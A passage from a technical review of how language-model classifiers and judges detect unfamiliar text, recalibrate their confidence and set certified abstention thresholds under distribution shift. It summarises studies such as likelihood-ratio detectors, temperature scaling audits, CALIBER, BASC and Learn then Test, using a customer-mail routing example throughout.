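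Li and colleagues' objection to distances concerns cases where the hidden states lack the relevant difference or where many other differences obscure it, so these successes do not refute it.

### Detectors built on large language models

Large language models make the likelihood ratio more attractive, because pretraining covers so much text that the pretrained model can substitute for the unknown distribution $q$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is the best possible score when both distributions are known. Using $p(x)$ alone amounts to assuming that all unfamiliar texts are equally likely, including random strings of characters. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* instead makes the more plausible assumption that unfamiliar text looks like ordinary language.

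The ratio can perform much better than the raw likelihood. With newsgroup posts as the familiar text and the much shorter SST-2 sentences as the unfamiliar text, the raw likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, while the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. Earlier work with GPT-2 had found the ratio inferior to another method, so model size seems to matter. The ratio also detected unseen kinds of request in SNIPS, a small set of voice commands, with an AUROC of 0.993. On CLINC150, which has 150 known intents, it reached only 0.917, while an older Mahalanobis detector that also used the intent labels scored 0.982.

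The assumption about ordinary language can fail on spam. In tests on company emails from Enron, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.991 and raw likelihood had 0.721. On text messages, raw likelihood did better, with 0.960 against 0.866 for the ratio. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to evade filters, so their messages are improbable under the pretrained model too, which lowers the ratio. Fine-tuning the second model on spam raised the AUROC to 1.000, but that requires examples of the unfamiliar text.

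Short questions are also difficult because the log ratio adds up small differences over tokens, and a question has few tokens. The researchers therefore let the fine-tuned model write an answer and computed the ratio on that as well. The answer can be stronger evidence than the question that the input is unfamiliar. For example, when MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, was asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered 30.

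When competition mathematics was the familiar text and yes-or-no questions were the unfamiliar text, the ratio on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130, and the ratio on the answer given the question had 0.751. For a model specialised in law, the ratio on the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.131 on the same yes-or-no questions, while the ratio on the answer alone had 0.888. Only the ratio on the answer alone stayed above 0.5 in every test, ranging from about 0.61 to 0.99 on these two models. Using the method on a new model therefore requires some unfamiliar questions to test which version works.

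A more recent approach keeps nearest neighbours but takes the hidden states from general-purpose embedding models, which map each text to a vector. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, use it to screen prompts for harmful content. They collected about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. For each of three embedding models, they compute four numbers for a new prompt:

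- whether it falls within the neighbourhood of any harmless prompt
- how many such neighbourhoods contain it, as a proportion
- what share of the harmless prompts fall within its own neighbourhood
- whether any of them does

They then fit a model of the 12 numbers to harmless prompts and flag unusual combinations. The last two numbers depend on a prompt's neighbourhood among the other prompts under test, so its score depends partly on the rest of the batch.

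On offensive tweets from the OffensEval dataset, one version of the detector caught 95% of the harmful texts while flagging 2.0% of the harmless prompts. The best specialised safety model in the comparison flagged more than half of them. But the harmless texts were instructions to a chatbot and the harmful ones were tweets, so the detector may have been responding largely to the change of source. A test with harmless tweets would settle this. Results were much more uneven on harmful text written as requests. The same version had an AUROC of 0.958 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, but 0.608 on BeaverTails, where DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, had 0.853.

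The name refers to typicality, the idea that a familiar input should resemble what usually occurs, not just have a high probability. If an embedding consists of 1,024 independent normal numbers with a variance of 1, nearly all embeddings lie at a distance of about 32 from the centre. Almost no text falls near the centre, even though the density is highest there. By the same reasoning, repetitive text can be atypical because its probability is unusually high. Li and colleagues reply that typicality depends on the feature one measures. The central point has an extremely unusual distance, zero, but the average of its 1,024 numbers is ordinary. The strength of *Trust the Typical* therefore depends on whether its embeddings represent harmfulness or only style.

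### From the expected change to a score

No score wins everywhere, so the choice should start from the change the company expects.

| Expected change | Score to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New source, topic or style with the same labels | Distance in a pretrained model, or a likelihood ratio | Flags much text that the classifier labels correctly |
| New classes in a familiar style | Nearest-neighbour distance in the fine-tuned classifier, with energy as a cheap alternative | Misses classes that share features with known ones |
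| Longer or shorter text | Likelihood ratio or perplexity, never raw probability | Very short texts give little evidence |
| Deliberate misspelling | Raw likelihood on texts of similar length | Fails if ordinary customers also misspell words |
| Repetition | Perplexity with a lower and an upper limit | A sender can aim for the range between them |
| Small edits that reverse the meaning | None of these scores is reliable | Finding the errors requires labelled examples |
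| Short questions to a specialised model | Likelihood ratio on the generated answer | The best version differs between models |

Before relying on a score, the company should test it on at least two unfamiliar sets, each different from the familiar mail in its own way, and report each AUROC separately. If it uses one set to choose among scores or settings, it needs another to measure the result. Familiar and unfamiliar messages should have similar lengths in at least one test, or the score may be detecting only length. A few artificial messages with repeated phrases or shuffled words are easy to make and quickly show whether a score wrongly rates strange text as more familiar than ordinary mail. For each set, the company should also measure the classifier's accuracy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring messages, because a score can identify new mail perfectly and still be unrelated to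 errors. The company should choose the cut-off separately, based on how harmful mistakes would be.

For each message about the new product, the company could compute a likelihood ratio and a nearest-neighbour distance in the fine-tuned classifier. A billing complaint with an unfamiliar product name would probably raise the ratio more than the distance, and the existing classifier may well handle it. A question about pairing the product with a phone should raise both. If a labelled sample confirms this pattern, the company can let messages through when mainly the ratio is high and send them to a person when both scores are high.

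## Recalibrating a model for new text

Flagging unfamiliar messages doesn't correct the classifier's confidence in the messages the company lets through. To correct it, the company needs a function that converts the classifier's original confidence into a new one. Which function it can fit depends on the data it has from the new source. It has none before a product launch, unlabelled messages afterwards, and perhaps a few labelled ones later.

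### An audit of all three situations

Afrin and Shihab compared corrections for all three situations on the same data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 items from each of eight domains: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, two sets of yes-or-no questions, questions about a passage, summaries, programming and popular misconceptions. Eight open judges, the answer-grading models described earlier, scored the answers. The judges had 1 to 7 billion parameters. Moving each judge from each domain to each of the other seven gives 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 transfers. In the basic test, the researchers fitted a correction on 24 items from one domain and measured the Brier score on 24 items from another. The other 16 items from the second domain served as the user's sample of the target, with or without labels.

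Most of the comparison concerns temperature scaling and Platt scaling. With $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, Platt scaling turns a score $s$ into

$$g_{a,b}(s)=\sigma\Bigl(a\log\frac{s}{1-s}+b\Bigr),\quad a\ge 0$$

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $a=1/T$ and $b=0$, so it cannot shift all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases.

| What the user has | Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
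|---|---|---|---|
| No target text | Temperature from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| No target text | Temperature from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| No target text | Platt scaling from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| No target text | Isotonic regression from one other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| 16 unlabelled examples | Platt scaling with importance weights | −0.052 | 34% |
| 16 unlabelled examples | Platt scaling with a label-shift correction | +0.023 | 49% |
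| 16 labelled examples | Temperature from the target | −0.171 | 9% |
| 16 labelled examples | Platt scaling from the target | −0.136 | 12% |

Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its offset carries over the accuracy of the domain it was fitted on. In a fifth of the fits on a single domain, the slope $a$ was nearly zero, so every answer got the same probability, the share of correct answers in that domain. If that share is 90% and 30% of the answers in the new domain are correct, the Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6² = 0.57. Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 would yield a better score of 0.25.

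The judges' raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414. The best correction, a temperature fitted on target labels, lowered it to 0.243, hardly better than the 0.25 from scoring every answer 0.5. Most of the improvement came from moving extreme scores toward 0.5, which any large temperature does, whatever data it was fitted on.

The percentages are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0% to 24% for a temperature from the target, 2% to 26% for one from another domain, and 18% to 48% for Platt scaling from another domain. When a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B, wrote the answers, the percentages were 5%, 8% and 24%, in the same order.

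Corrections fitted on another domain did more harm to stronger judges. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started from a better Brier score, 0.299, and Platt scaling fitted on another domain made 55% of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from 0.232. Platt scaling worsened its score by 0.052 when fitted on another domain and improved it by 0.052 when fitted on 16 labels from the target domain. The trend is plausible, but the audit cannot establish it with only one frontier model and 40 items per domain. All the text was in English, and the labels for summaries and misconceptions came from word overlap, with a small model deciding the borderline cases.

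### Why the unlabelled examples did not help

Importance weighting needs an estimate of how much more common each familiar text is in the target. Afrin and Shihab obtained it from a classifier that predicts a question's domain from its words. If $c(x)$ is the predicted probability that question $x$ comes from the target, and $\rho$ is the target's share of the classifier's training texts, the weight is

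$$\hat w(x)=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

In the median case, the classifier separated the two domains perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. No familiar question resembled the target enough to get a noticeably larger weight than the others. For example, if $\rho$ is 0.4 and $c(x)$ is 0.2 for every familiar question, each weight is 0.375, and equal weights leave the fit unchanged. The Brier score was 0.362 with and without weighting. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which is normally a good sign but here means that the weights had no effect.

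The code worked on an artificial covariate shift where the two sets of scores overlapped. Estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as far as the exact weights did (0.257). The failure on real text therefore seems to come from a lack of overlap, at least when word counts represent the text. The AUROC of 1.0 probably exaggerates this lack of overlap, because the researchers trained the classifier on only 40 questions and computed the weights on those same questions. With far more words than questions, such a classifier could separate almost any two samples. Still, mathematics problems and programming tasks share little vocabulary.

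The label-shift correction uses the unlabelled scores to estimate the share of correct answers in the target, $\pi_t$, and then adjusts each probability $q$ from its value under the old share, $\pi_s$:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

This assumes that correct answers have the same distribution of scores in both domains, and that wrong answers do too. Suppose a judge gives summaries higher scores than mathematics answers, whether or not they are correct. The high scores then inflate the estimate of $\pi_t$, and the correction raises every probability. When Afrin and Shihab changed only the share of correct answers, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On the real transfers, it was the only method with a worse average than the raw scores. As the earlier proof showed, label-free repair isn't guaranteed to work without an assumption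 about the shift, and neither of the usual assumptions was usable here.

### What recalibration leaves unchanged

A correction can make the probabilities accurate without making the model any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Let $g$ be strictly increasing, and let $S^+$ and $S^-$ be the scores of a random right answer and a random wrong one. Then $g(S^+)>g(S^-)$ exactly when $S^+>S^-$, and ties remain ties, so

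$$\text{AUROC}(g(S))=P(S^+>S^-)+\tfrac12P(S^+=S^-)=\text{AUROC}(S)$$

The same reasoning applies to refusals. If the company sends the least confident 30% of its mail to a person, it will send the same 30% after a strictly increasing correction, and accuracy on the other 70% will not change. In the audit, the average AUROC was 0.611 both before and after temperature scaling, regardless of where the temperature came from.

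Temperature scaling is a strictly increasing function of a single score, such as a judge's, so it preserves the ranking of messages. But it can change their ranking by top probability when a classifier has three or more labels. For example, one message might have probabilities of 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, and another 0.51, 0.49 and 0. A temperature of 2 lowers the top probability of the first to 0.48 and of the second to 0.505, so the second now ranks higher, which is not necessarily an improvement.

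Recalibration can lead to worse decisions if the threshold stays the same. Afrin and Shihab simulated a system that accepts an answer when the confidence is at least 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.5 for each refusal. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below 0.5. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. If the slope was positive, Platt scaling did not change how the answers ranked by confidence, so lowering the threshold to accept 74% again would have restored the original decisions.

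### How much of a correction survives corrupted text

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, studied a smaller change than moving a judge from mathematics to summaries. They altered the surface of texts whose correct labels they already had. They tested Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They corrected its confidences with a histogram map, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of the bin it falls into. They fitted the map on clean text from four sets and applied it to the same items after six kinds of change: typos at two rates, upper case, lower case without punctuation, cutting the text in half, and removing its tone.

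Upper case did the most damage, lowering Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raising its ECE, averaged over groups of similar questions, from 0.170 to 0.260. The map fitted on clean text reduced the ECE to 0.169, while a map fitted on the upper-case text reduced it to 0.116. The clean-text map therefore achieved 63% of the possible reduction (0.091 of 0.144). For a second version of the model, fine-tuned on similar data, the corresponding share was only 38%.

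After correction, confidence on upper-case text was about as miscalibrated as uncorrected confidence on clean text. The correction may help less on text from a new source, because the upper-case items kept their original content and labels. A language model also wrote and labelled all the items.

In a harder test, Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven evaluation sets and applied them to the seventh, holding out each set in turn. The average group ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they split the items at random. Calibration became worse on two sets, one with text in 12 languages and one about urgency.

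### Newer methods that need no target text

All the corrections so far apply one function to every input. Gasparin and Detommaso (2024), in *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, instead lower the confidence more for inputs that lie further from the training set. They measure the nearest-neighbour distance $d$ in the model's hidden states and mix the model's probabilities with a uniform guess over the $K$ labels:

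$$p_{\text{new}}(k\mid x)=e^{-\phi d}\,p(k\mid x)+\bigl(1-e^{-\phi d}\bigr)\frac1K$$

If a model choosing between two labels starts with a confidence of 0.95, the method lowers it to 0.905 for a nearby text with $e^{-\phi d}=0.9$ and to 0.59 for a distant one with $e^{-\phi d}=0.2$. The method chooses $\phi$ using labelled familiar text and unlabelled text from any other dataset, which need not resemble the eventual target or even suit the task. This choice balances calibration on the familiar text against how well confidence separates the two sets.

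The tests kept the task and the labels but changed the source of the text. The table gives ECE on the new source.

| Model | Change of source | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Distance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Paraphrases, Quora to tweets | 11.3% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| RoBERTa | Paraphrases, Quora to tweets | 12.4% | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| BERT | Inference, SNLI to MNLI | 13.6% | 6.2% | 2.8% |
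| RoBERTa | Inference, SNLI to MNLI | 11.6% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

Ordinary temperature scaling did better than the method in one of the four cases. The method also gave better calibration than temperature scaling on film reviews and newsgroup posts with random typos, especially when the typos were frequent.

This correction can change the ranking of inputs because distance adds information that the old score did not contain. But it can only lower confidence, so it helps when unfamiliar text is also harder. On text like the Yelp reviews, which RoBERTa handled as well as familiar reviews, a distance penalty would lower confidence that was already correct.

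When a model writes its answers, developers can train its stated confidence directly. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains two probability estimates per question, one given before the model starts reasoning and one after it has answered. The reward for the early estimate is $1-(p_{\text{pre}}-\bar c)^2$, where $\bar c$ is the share of correct answers across several training attempts at the same question. It uses this share because the outcome of a particular attempt can't be known before the reasoning starts. The reward for the late estimate is $1-(p_{\text{post}}-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 if that attempt's answer was correct and 0 if it was not. Further rewards for correct answers keep the model from earning a high reward by confidently predicting its own failure.

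The training data were 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Three of the four test sets differ greatly from these problems in both subject and format. The table gives the ECE of the final stated confidence before and after this training, for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters.

| Test questions | 7B before | 7B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems from the same source | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 |
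| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 |

These are large reductions on data unlike the training data, but they don't make the confidence usable everywhere. Both models get only 5% of SimpleQA right, so stating 5% confidence for every answer would have been far better calibrated. On GPQA, the smaller model's AUROC hardly moved, from 0.584 to 0.585, which means its confidence levels became more suitable overall but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. A rival training method also gave the larger model a lower ECE on SimpleQA (0.374).

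Calibration on familiar text can be a poor guide to calibration on new text, as one comparison by Finlay and colleagues shows. They swapped the two rewards, so that the early estimate depended on the single attempt and the late one on the average. For the smaller model, the swap slightly improved ECE on the held-out mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024. On SimpleQA it raised ECE from 0.296 to 0.529, and the swapped version did worse on all three distant test sets at both model sizes.

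The confidence can also come from a different model. Base models are often well calibrated on short answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues found, but the training that turns them into chat assistants tends to make them overconfident. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the chat model answer, feeds the question and answer to its base model, and uses the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence. This needs no data, but it requires a second model and a second pass. A variant that needs less compute learns a linear map from the chat model's last hidden state to the base model's, using questions without answers, and then applies only the base model's output layer.

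With Llama 3.1 8B, running the full base model lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031. On two other sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and SQuAD, ECE was still above 0.2 for all three models tested. To test transfer, Tan and colleagues trained the linear map on one of four sets of factual questions and applied it to the others. Its average ECE was practically the same as when it was trained and tested on the same set, whereas the average ECE of temperature scaling rose by 0.089. This is a near shift, because all four sets ask for short factual answers. Temperature scaling also had the advantage of labels from its training set. Its ECE started at an average of 0.063, compared with 0.203 for the linear map, so it was still better calibrated on average after the move.

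### Newer methods that use unlabelled target text

Agreement between repeated answers is another substitute for labels. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* introduces a method called BASC that needs only two answers to each unlabelled question. Write $B=1$ if the answers agree and $B=0$ if they don't, and let $S$ be the chance that a fresh answer would agree with the first one. A single comparison is a very noisy measure of $S$, but it is right on average. Among all questions whose first answer has the same score $U$,

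$$\mathbb{E}[B\mid U]=\mathbb{E}[S\mid U]$$

Isotonic regression on many such pairs can therefore learn how often answers with a given score repeat. The model then answers each question once, and the fitted function turns that answer's score into a confidence. The score can be the token probability or a separate estimate that the method learns from the model's hidden state.

The method's guarantee concerns agreement. For a correct answer $Z=1$ and a wrong one $Z=0$, the error of a confidence $C$ has two possible sources:

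$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\bigr|\le\bigl|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|$$

Adding unlabelled questions shrinks the first term on the right but not the second, which is large when a model repeats the same mistake. For example, a model that sends "I have a problem with the charge" to billing every time gets perfect agreement, even if customers now mean a battery's charge.

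When the unlabelled questions came from the same dataset as the test, the average ECE for token probabilities fell from 0.102 to 0.045 on mathematics and from 0.293 to 0.094 on factual and science questions. The next table gives the results, averaged over up to nine reasoning models, when the unlabelled questions came from a different dataset.

| Change between fitting and testing | Token probability | BASC on token probability | BASC with a learned score |
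|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages, same kind of mathematics | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Another mathematics dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Another set of factual or science questions | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

These are all moderate changes within one kind of task, yet one of them made the simpler variant worse than no correction. A user who has unlabelled target questions should fit the method on those.

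The paper also found that confidence from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models it tested. This limits how far Tan and colleagues' results extend beyond short factual answers.

A model can also adapt while it is in use. SECL, from Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, starts from the observation that many models judge an answer better than their stated confidence suggests. The method asks the unmodified model whether its answer is true, does the same for several alternative answers, and converts the relative probabilities of "True" into a reference value $c^*$. It then trains a small set of added parameters to move the stated confidence $c$ towards

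$$\hat c=c+0.5\cdot\text{clip}(c^*-c,\,-0.15,\,0.15)$$

where clip limits the difference to 0.15 in either direction. If the model states 0.9 and the reference value is 0.3, the new target is 0.825. Training starts only when the uncertainty of the model's output changes noticeably, and then lasts for 50 questions.

Hedna and colleagues gave four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions from each of four subjects: school mathematics, general knowledge, school science and popular misconceptions. ECE fell by 56% to 78%, although the models trained on only 6% to 26% of the questions. When the subjects came in reverse order, ECE fell by 16% to 60%. AUROC also fell for three of the models, in one case from 0.600 to 0.521, so their ranking got worse as their calibration improved.

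The four subjects differ greatly, but the method trains on questions from the same stream it is tested on. The experiment therefore measures adaptation to new text as it arrives, and provides little evidence about text the model has not yet seen. The method itself runs without correct answers, but the researchers used them to choose its settings by comparing results on these benchmarks.

SECL depends on how well calibrated its reference value is. For Qwen 2.5-3B, the reference value was worse calibrated than the model's stated confidence, and SECL brought no improvement. When the researchers replaced the reference value with agreement between ten answers, the ECE of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose to 0.432, compared with 0.170 without adaptation. Agreement did work for BASC, but with different models and questions. Without some labels, a user cannot tell whether agreement will improve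 calibration or worsen it.

### What a few labels are good for

Fitting a single temperature takes few labels because it is only one number. With 16 labels, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is at most 12.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to correct severely overconfident judge models, but not a classifier whose confidence is off by 5 points.

Khan and Misri measured how many labelled items per group each method needed to bring the average group ECE below 65% of its original value. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling 20, a histogram map 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 40 or more items per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling.

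The company could also use its labels to check whether an old correction still works, for instance by comparing accuracy on old and new text. In the audit by Afrin and Shihab, this accuracy gap was only weakly related to how much Platt scaling helped or harmed (correlation 0.25, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and the correlation fell to 0.09 on the second model's answers. They also built a formal test that rejects a correction only if the data show that its calibration error exceeds a chosen limit. With 16 labels per domain, the test has to allow for an error of 0.44 in each average, and it never rejected a correction. In simulations with 1,024 labels and a limit of 0.10, it rejected 13% of the bad corrections. Fitting a temperature was a better use of the 16 labels.

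The effect of recalibration depends on which messages share a correction. Laya's ECE over all 1,065 items was an acceptable 0.073, but the model was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 11 or more options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. Using a single temperature for all items raised the ECE to 0.173, while using a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039.

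Separate temperatures can also improve a system's choice of which inputs to refuse, because they change how inputs from different groups rank against each other by confidence. Suppose the company receives 100 familiar messages and 100 about the new product, with the accuracies from the earlier example, and can forward only 50 automatically. The classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to 50 messages of each kind, and it is right on 45 of the familiar ones and 30 of the new ones. If the company picks 50 of these 100 at random, about 75% will reach the right department. If it applies the temperature of 5.4 to the new messages only, their confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.60 while the familiar ones stay at 0.9. The company then forwards the 50 familiar messages, and 90% reach the right department.

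## Setting thresholds for abstaining and watching for change

To act on its scores, the company needs a rule for which messages to forward automatically. The usual rule is a threshold: the system forwards a message if its score is good enough and otherwise abstains, which here means passing it to a person. Let $r(x)$ be a risk score, higher for messages the classifier is more likely to get wrong, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. The system's coverage is the share of messages it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

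$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=P(r(X)\le\tau),\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=P(Y=0\mid r(X)\le\tau)$$

On familiar mail, if the company forwards only the messages with a confidence of 0.9, coverage is 50% and selective risk is 10%. If it forwards all of them, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 25%. On mail about the new product, coverage under these two rules is again 50% and 100%, but selective risk is 40% and 45%.

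The right threshold depends on costs. Suppose misrouting a message costs five times as much as having a person read it. If the model's routing has a probability $p$ of being right, forwarding the message costs $5(1-p)$ on average and reading it costs 1, so the company should forward it if $p$ is at least 0.8. This works only if $p$ is accurate. When the model routes a new message with a confidence of 0.9, it is right 60% of the time, so forwarding the message costs 2 on average, twice as much as reading it.

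### How many flagged messages are unfamiliar

The company could instead set a threshold on an OOD score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a way to do this that limits the share of false alarms and needs no labels. With 999 familiar messages, for example, the company sets the threshold at the 950th lowest score. The next familiar message then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it. The method does not control how many unfamiliar messages go undetected.

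Suppose 200 of 10,000 messages are unfamiliar, and the threshold passes 95% of the familiar messages and 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 570 flagged messages, or 14%, are unfamiliar, and 120 unfamiliar messages get through. If half the messages were unfamiliar, 89% of the flags would be correct, but 3,000 unfamiliar messages would get through and make up 39% of everything the system forwards. The share of correct flags is therefore a poor measure of how well the threshold protects the company.

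Many of the correctly flagged messages also didn't need a flag. If the classifier is right about 55% of unfamiliar messages, it would have sent 44 of these 80 to the right department anyway.

### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliarity

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, an early study of abstention on new text, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) made the same objection to flagging everything unfamiliar. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, whose questions ask for a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 40% to 48% on four other datasets and 18% on a fifth. Its confidence did not fall enough to match. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere. A single confidence threshold therefore rejects too many familiar questions and accepts too many unfamiliar ones.

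The researchers trained a second model, a random forest, to predict whether the first model's answer was right. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, and this one used only the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest answer probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from a different dataset that neither model had seen. The table gives the average coverage over all 20 pairings at two levels of accuracy.

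| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Own confidence, after training the model on the extra dataset too | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Examples from one unfamiliar source helped the predictor with another, especially when the two were similar. The advantage nearly disappeared when all the test questions came from a single source, because the model's own confidence already ranked those questions well. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), rejecting the least certain 1% to 15% of texts consistently improved classification on familiar domains, but the gains were smaller and less stable out of distribution.

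The last row of the table follows from a simple limit. If the overall error rate is $\mu$ and the target is $\alpha$, the right answers among those given cannot outnumber the right answers available, so $\text{coverage}\times(1-\alpha)\le 1-\mu$. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, states this as a minimum share of abstentions:

$$P(\text{abstain})\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

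On the new mail, where $\mu$ is 0.45, the company must withhold at least 39% of messages to meet a 10% error target. Its actual classifier cannot meet that target, because it is wrong 40% of the time even at its highest confidence.

Kamath and colleagues used the test labels to measure coverage, so their results show how well each score could perform, but not how to choose a threshold beforehand.

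### Certifying a threshold

A threshold can meet a target error rate on a labelled sample by luck, and trying many thresholds makes this more likely. The obvious method of labelling some messages and choosing the most lenient threshold that meets the target can therefore select one that misses it on new messages. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports 190 evaluations in which the calibration and test data came from the same source. Thresholds chosen this way fell short of the target accuracy in 147 of them, while those chosen by a procedure called Learn then Test met it in all 190.

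Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, designed the procedure to ensure that the true error rate exceeds the target $\alpha$ with a probability of at most $\delta$:

$$P\bigl(\text{risk}(\hat\tau)\le\alpha\bigr)\ge1-\delta$$

The probability refers to the random draw of calibration messages. For abstention, the procedure has three steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds from strict to lenient, without looking at the calibration labels.
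2. At each threshold, count the answers $n$ and the errors $e$, and compute an upper bound $\bar r$ on the error rate. This is the rate at which $e$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta$, so that $P(\text{Binomial}(n,\bar r)\le e)=\delta$.
3. If the bound is at most $\alpha$, accept the threshold and test the next one. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold accepted. If none passes, abstain on everything.

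Testing many thresholds does not weaken the guarantee. The procedure can end at an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first unsafe one on the list, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

Under the bound, a threshold passes only if its error rate on the sample is below $\alpha$ by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, a threshold passes with no errors in 22 answers, at most 5 in 100, or at most 87 in 1,000.

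The classifier is wrong on 10% of familiar messages even at its highest confidence, so the company could not certify an error rate of 10% even if it labelled more mail. Among the 100 familiar messages, the classifier made 5 errors in 50 answers at a confidence of 0.9, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 18%. That threshold meets a target of 20%, but the next one, 0.6, fails because it produces 25 errors in 100 answers. The company would therefore forward messages with a confidence of 0.9 and expect an error rate below 20%, but the rate would be 40% on mail about the new product.

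The guarantee does not cover that mail because the binomial calculation assumes that calibration and future messages come from the same source. If the error rate changes, the old count can't be used to estimate the new rate.

Tests confirm that thresholds certified on one data source often fail on another. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* examined Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option a caller supplies. A threshold calibrated in English to give 95% accuracy did so in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets in 16 cases where the overall error rate was above the target. In 14 of those cases, the error rate with the threshold applied still exceeded the target.

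### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one. In the simplest version, the company computes $s_i=1-p(k_i\mid x_i)$ for each of $n$ calibration messages, where $k_i$ is the correct label. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as $\hat q$. For a new message, the set contains every label with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. With 99 calibration messages and $\alpha$ at 10%, $\hat q$ is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

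If the new message comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that the score falls within the first 90 places and the set contains the correct label. This argument fails if the source changes, as does the binomial one.

A system can answer when the set contains one label and abstain otherwise, but the 90% guarantee applies to all sets together. Suppose 50 of 100 messages get a single label and the other 50 get several. If ten sets miss the correct label and all ten are single-label sets, the guarantee holds but 20% of the system's answers are wrong.

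### A comparison on ten kinds of shift

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on text that differed from the training data in known ways. The researchers used small open models, mainly the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Each model read a numbered list of options, and the researchers took the probability it gave each number as its confidence in that option. They fine-tuned the models on news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no questions and school science.

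The ten test environments covered four kinds of change. Three were new domains: banking requests with 77 possible intents, financial tweets with 20 topics, and the MMLU exam questions. Two used news articles whose categories varied widely in frequency. In another, half the requests fitted only "none of the above". The other four changed the list of options by reordering it, rewording it, adding a near-duplicate or removing the correct option.

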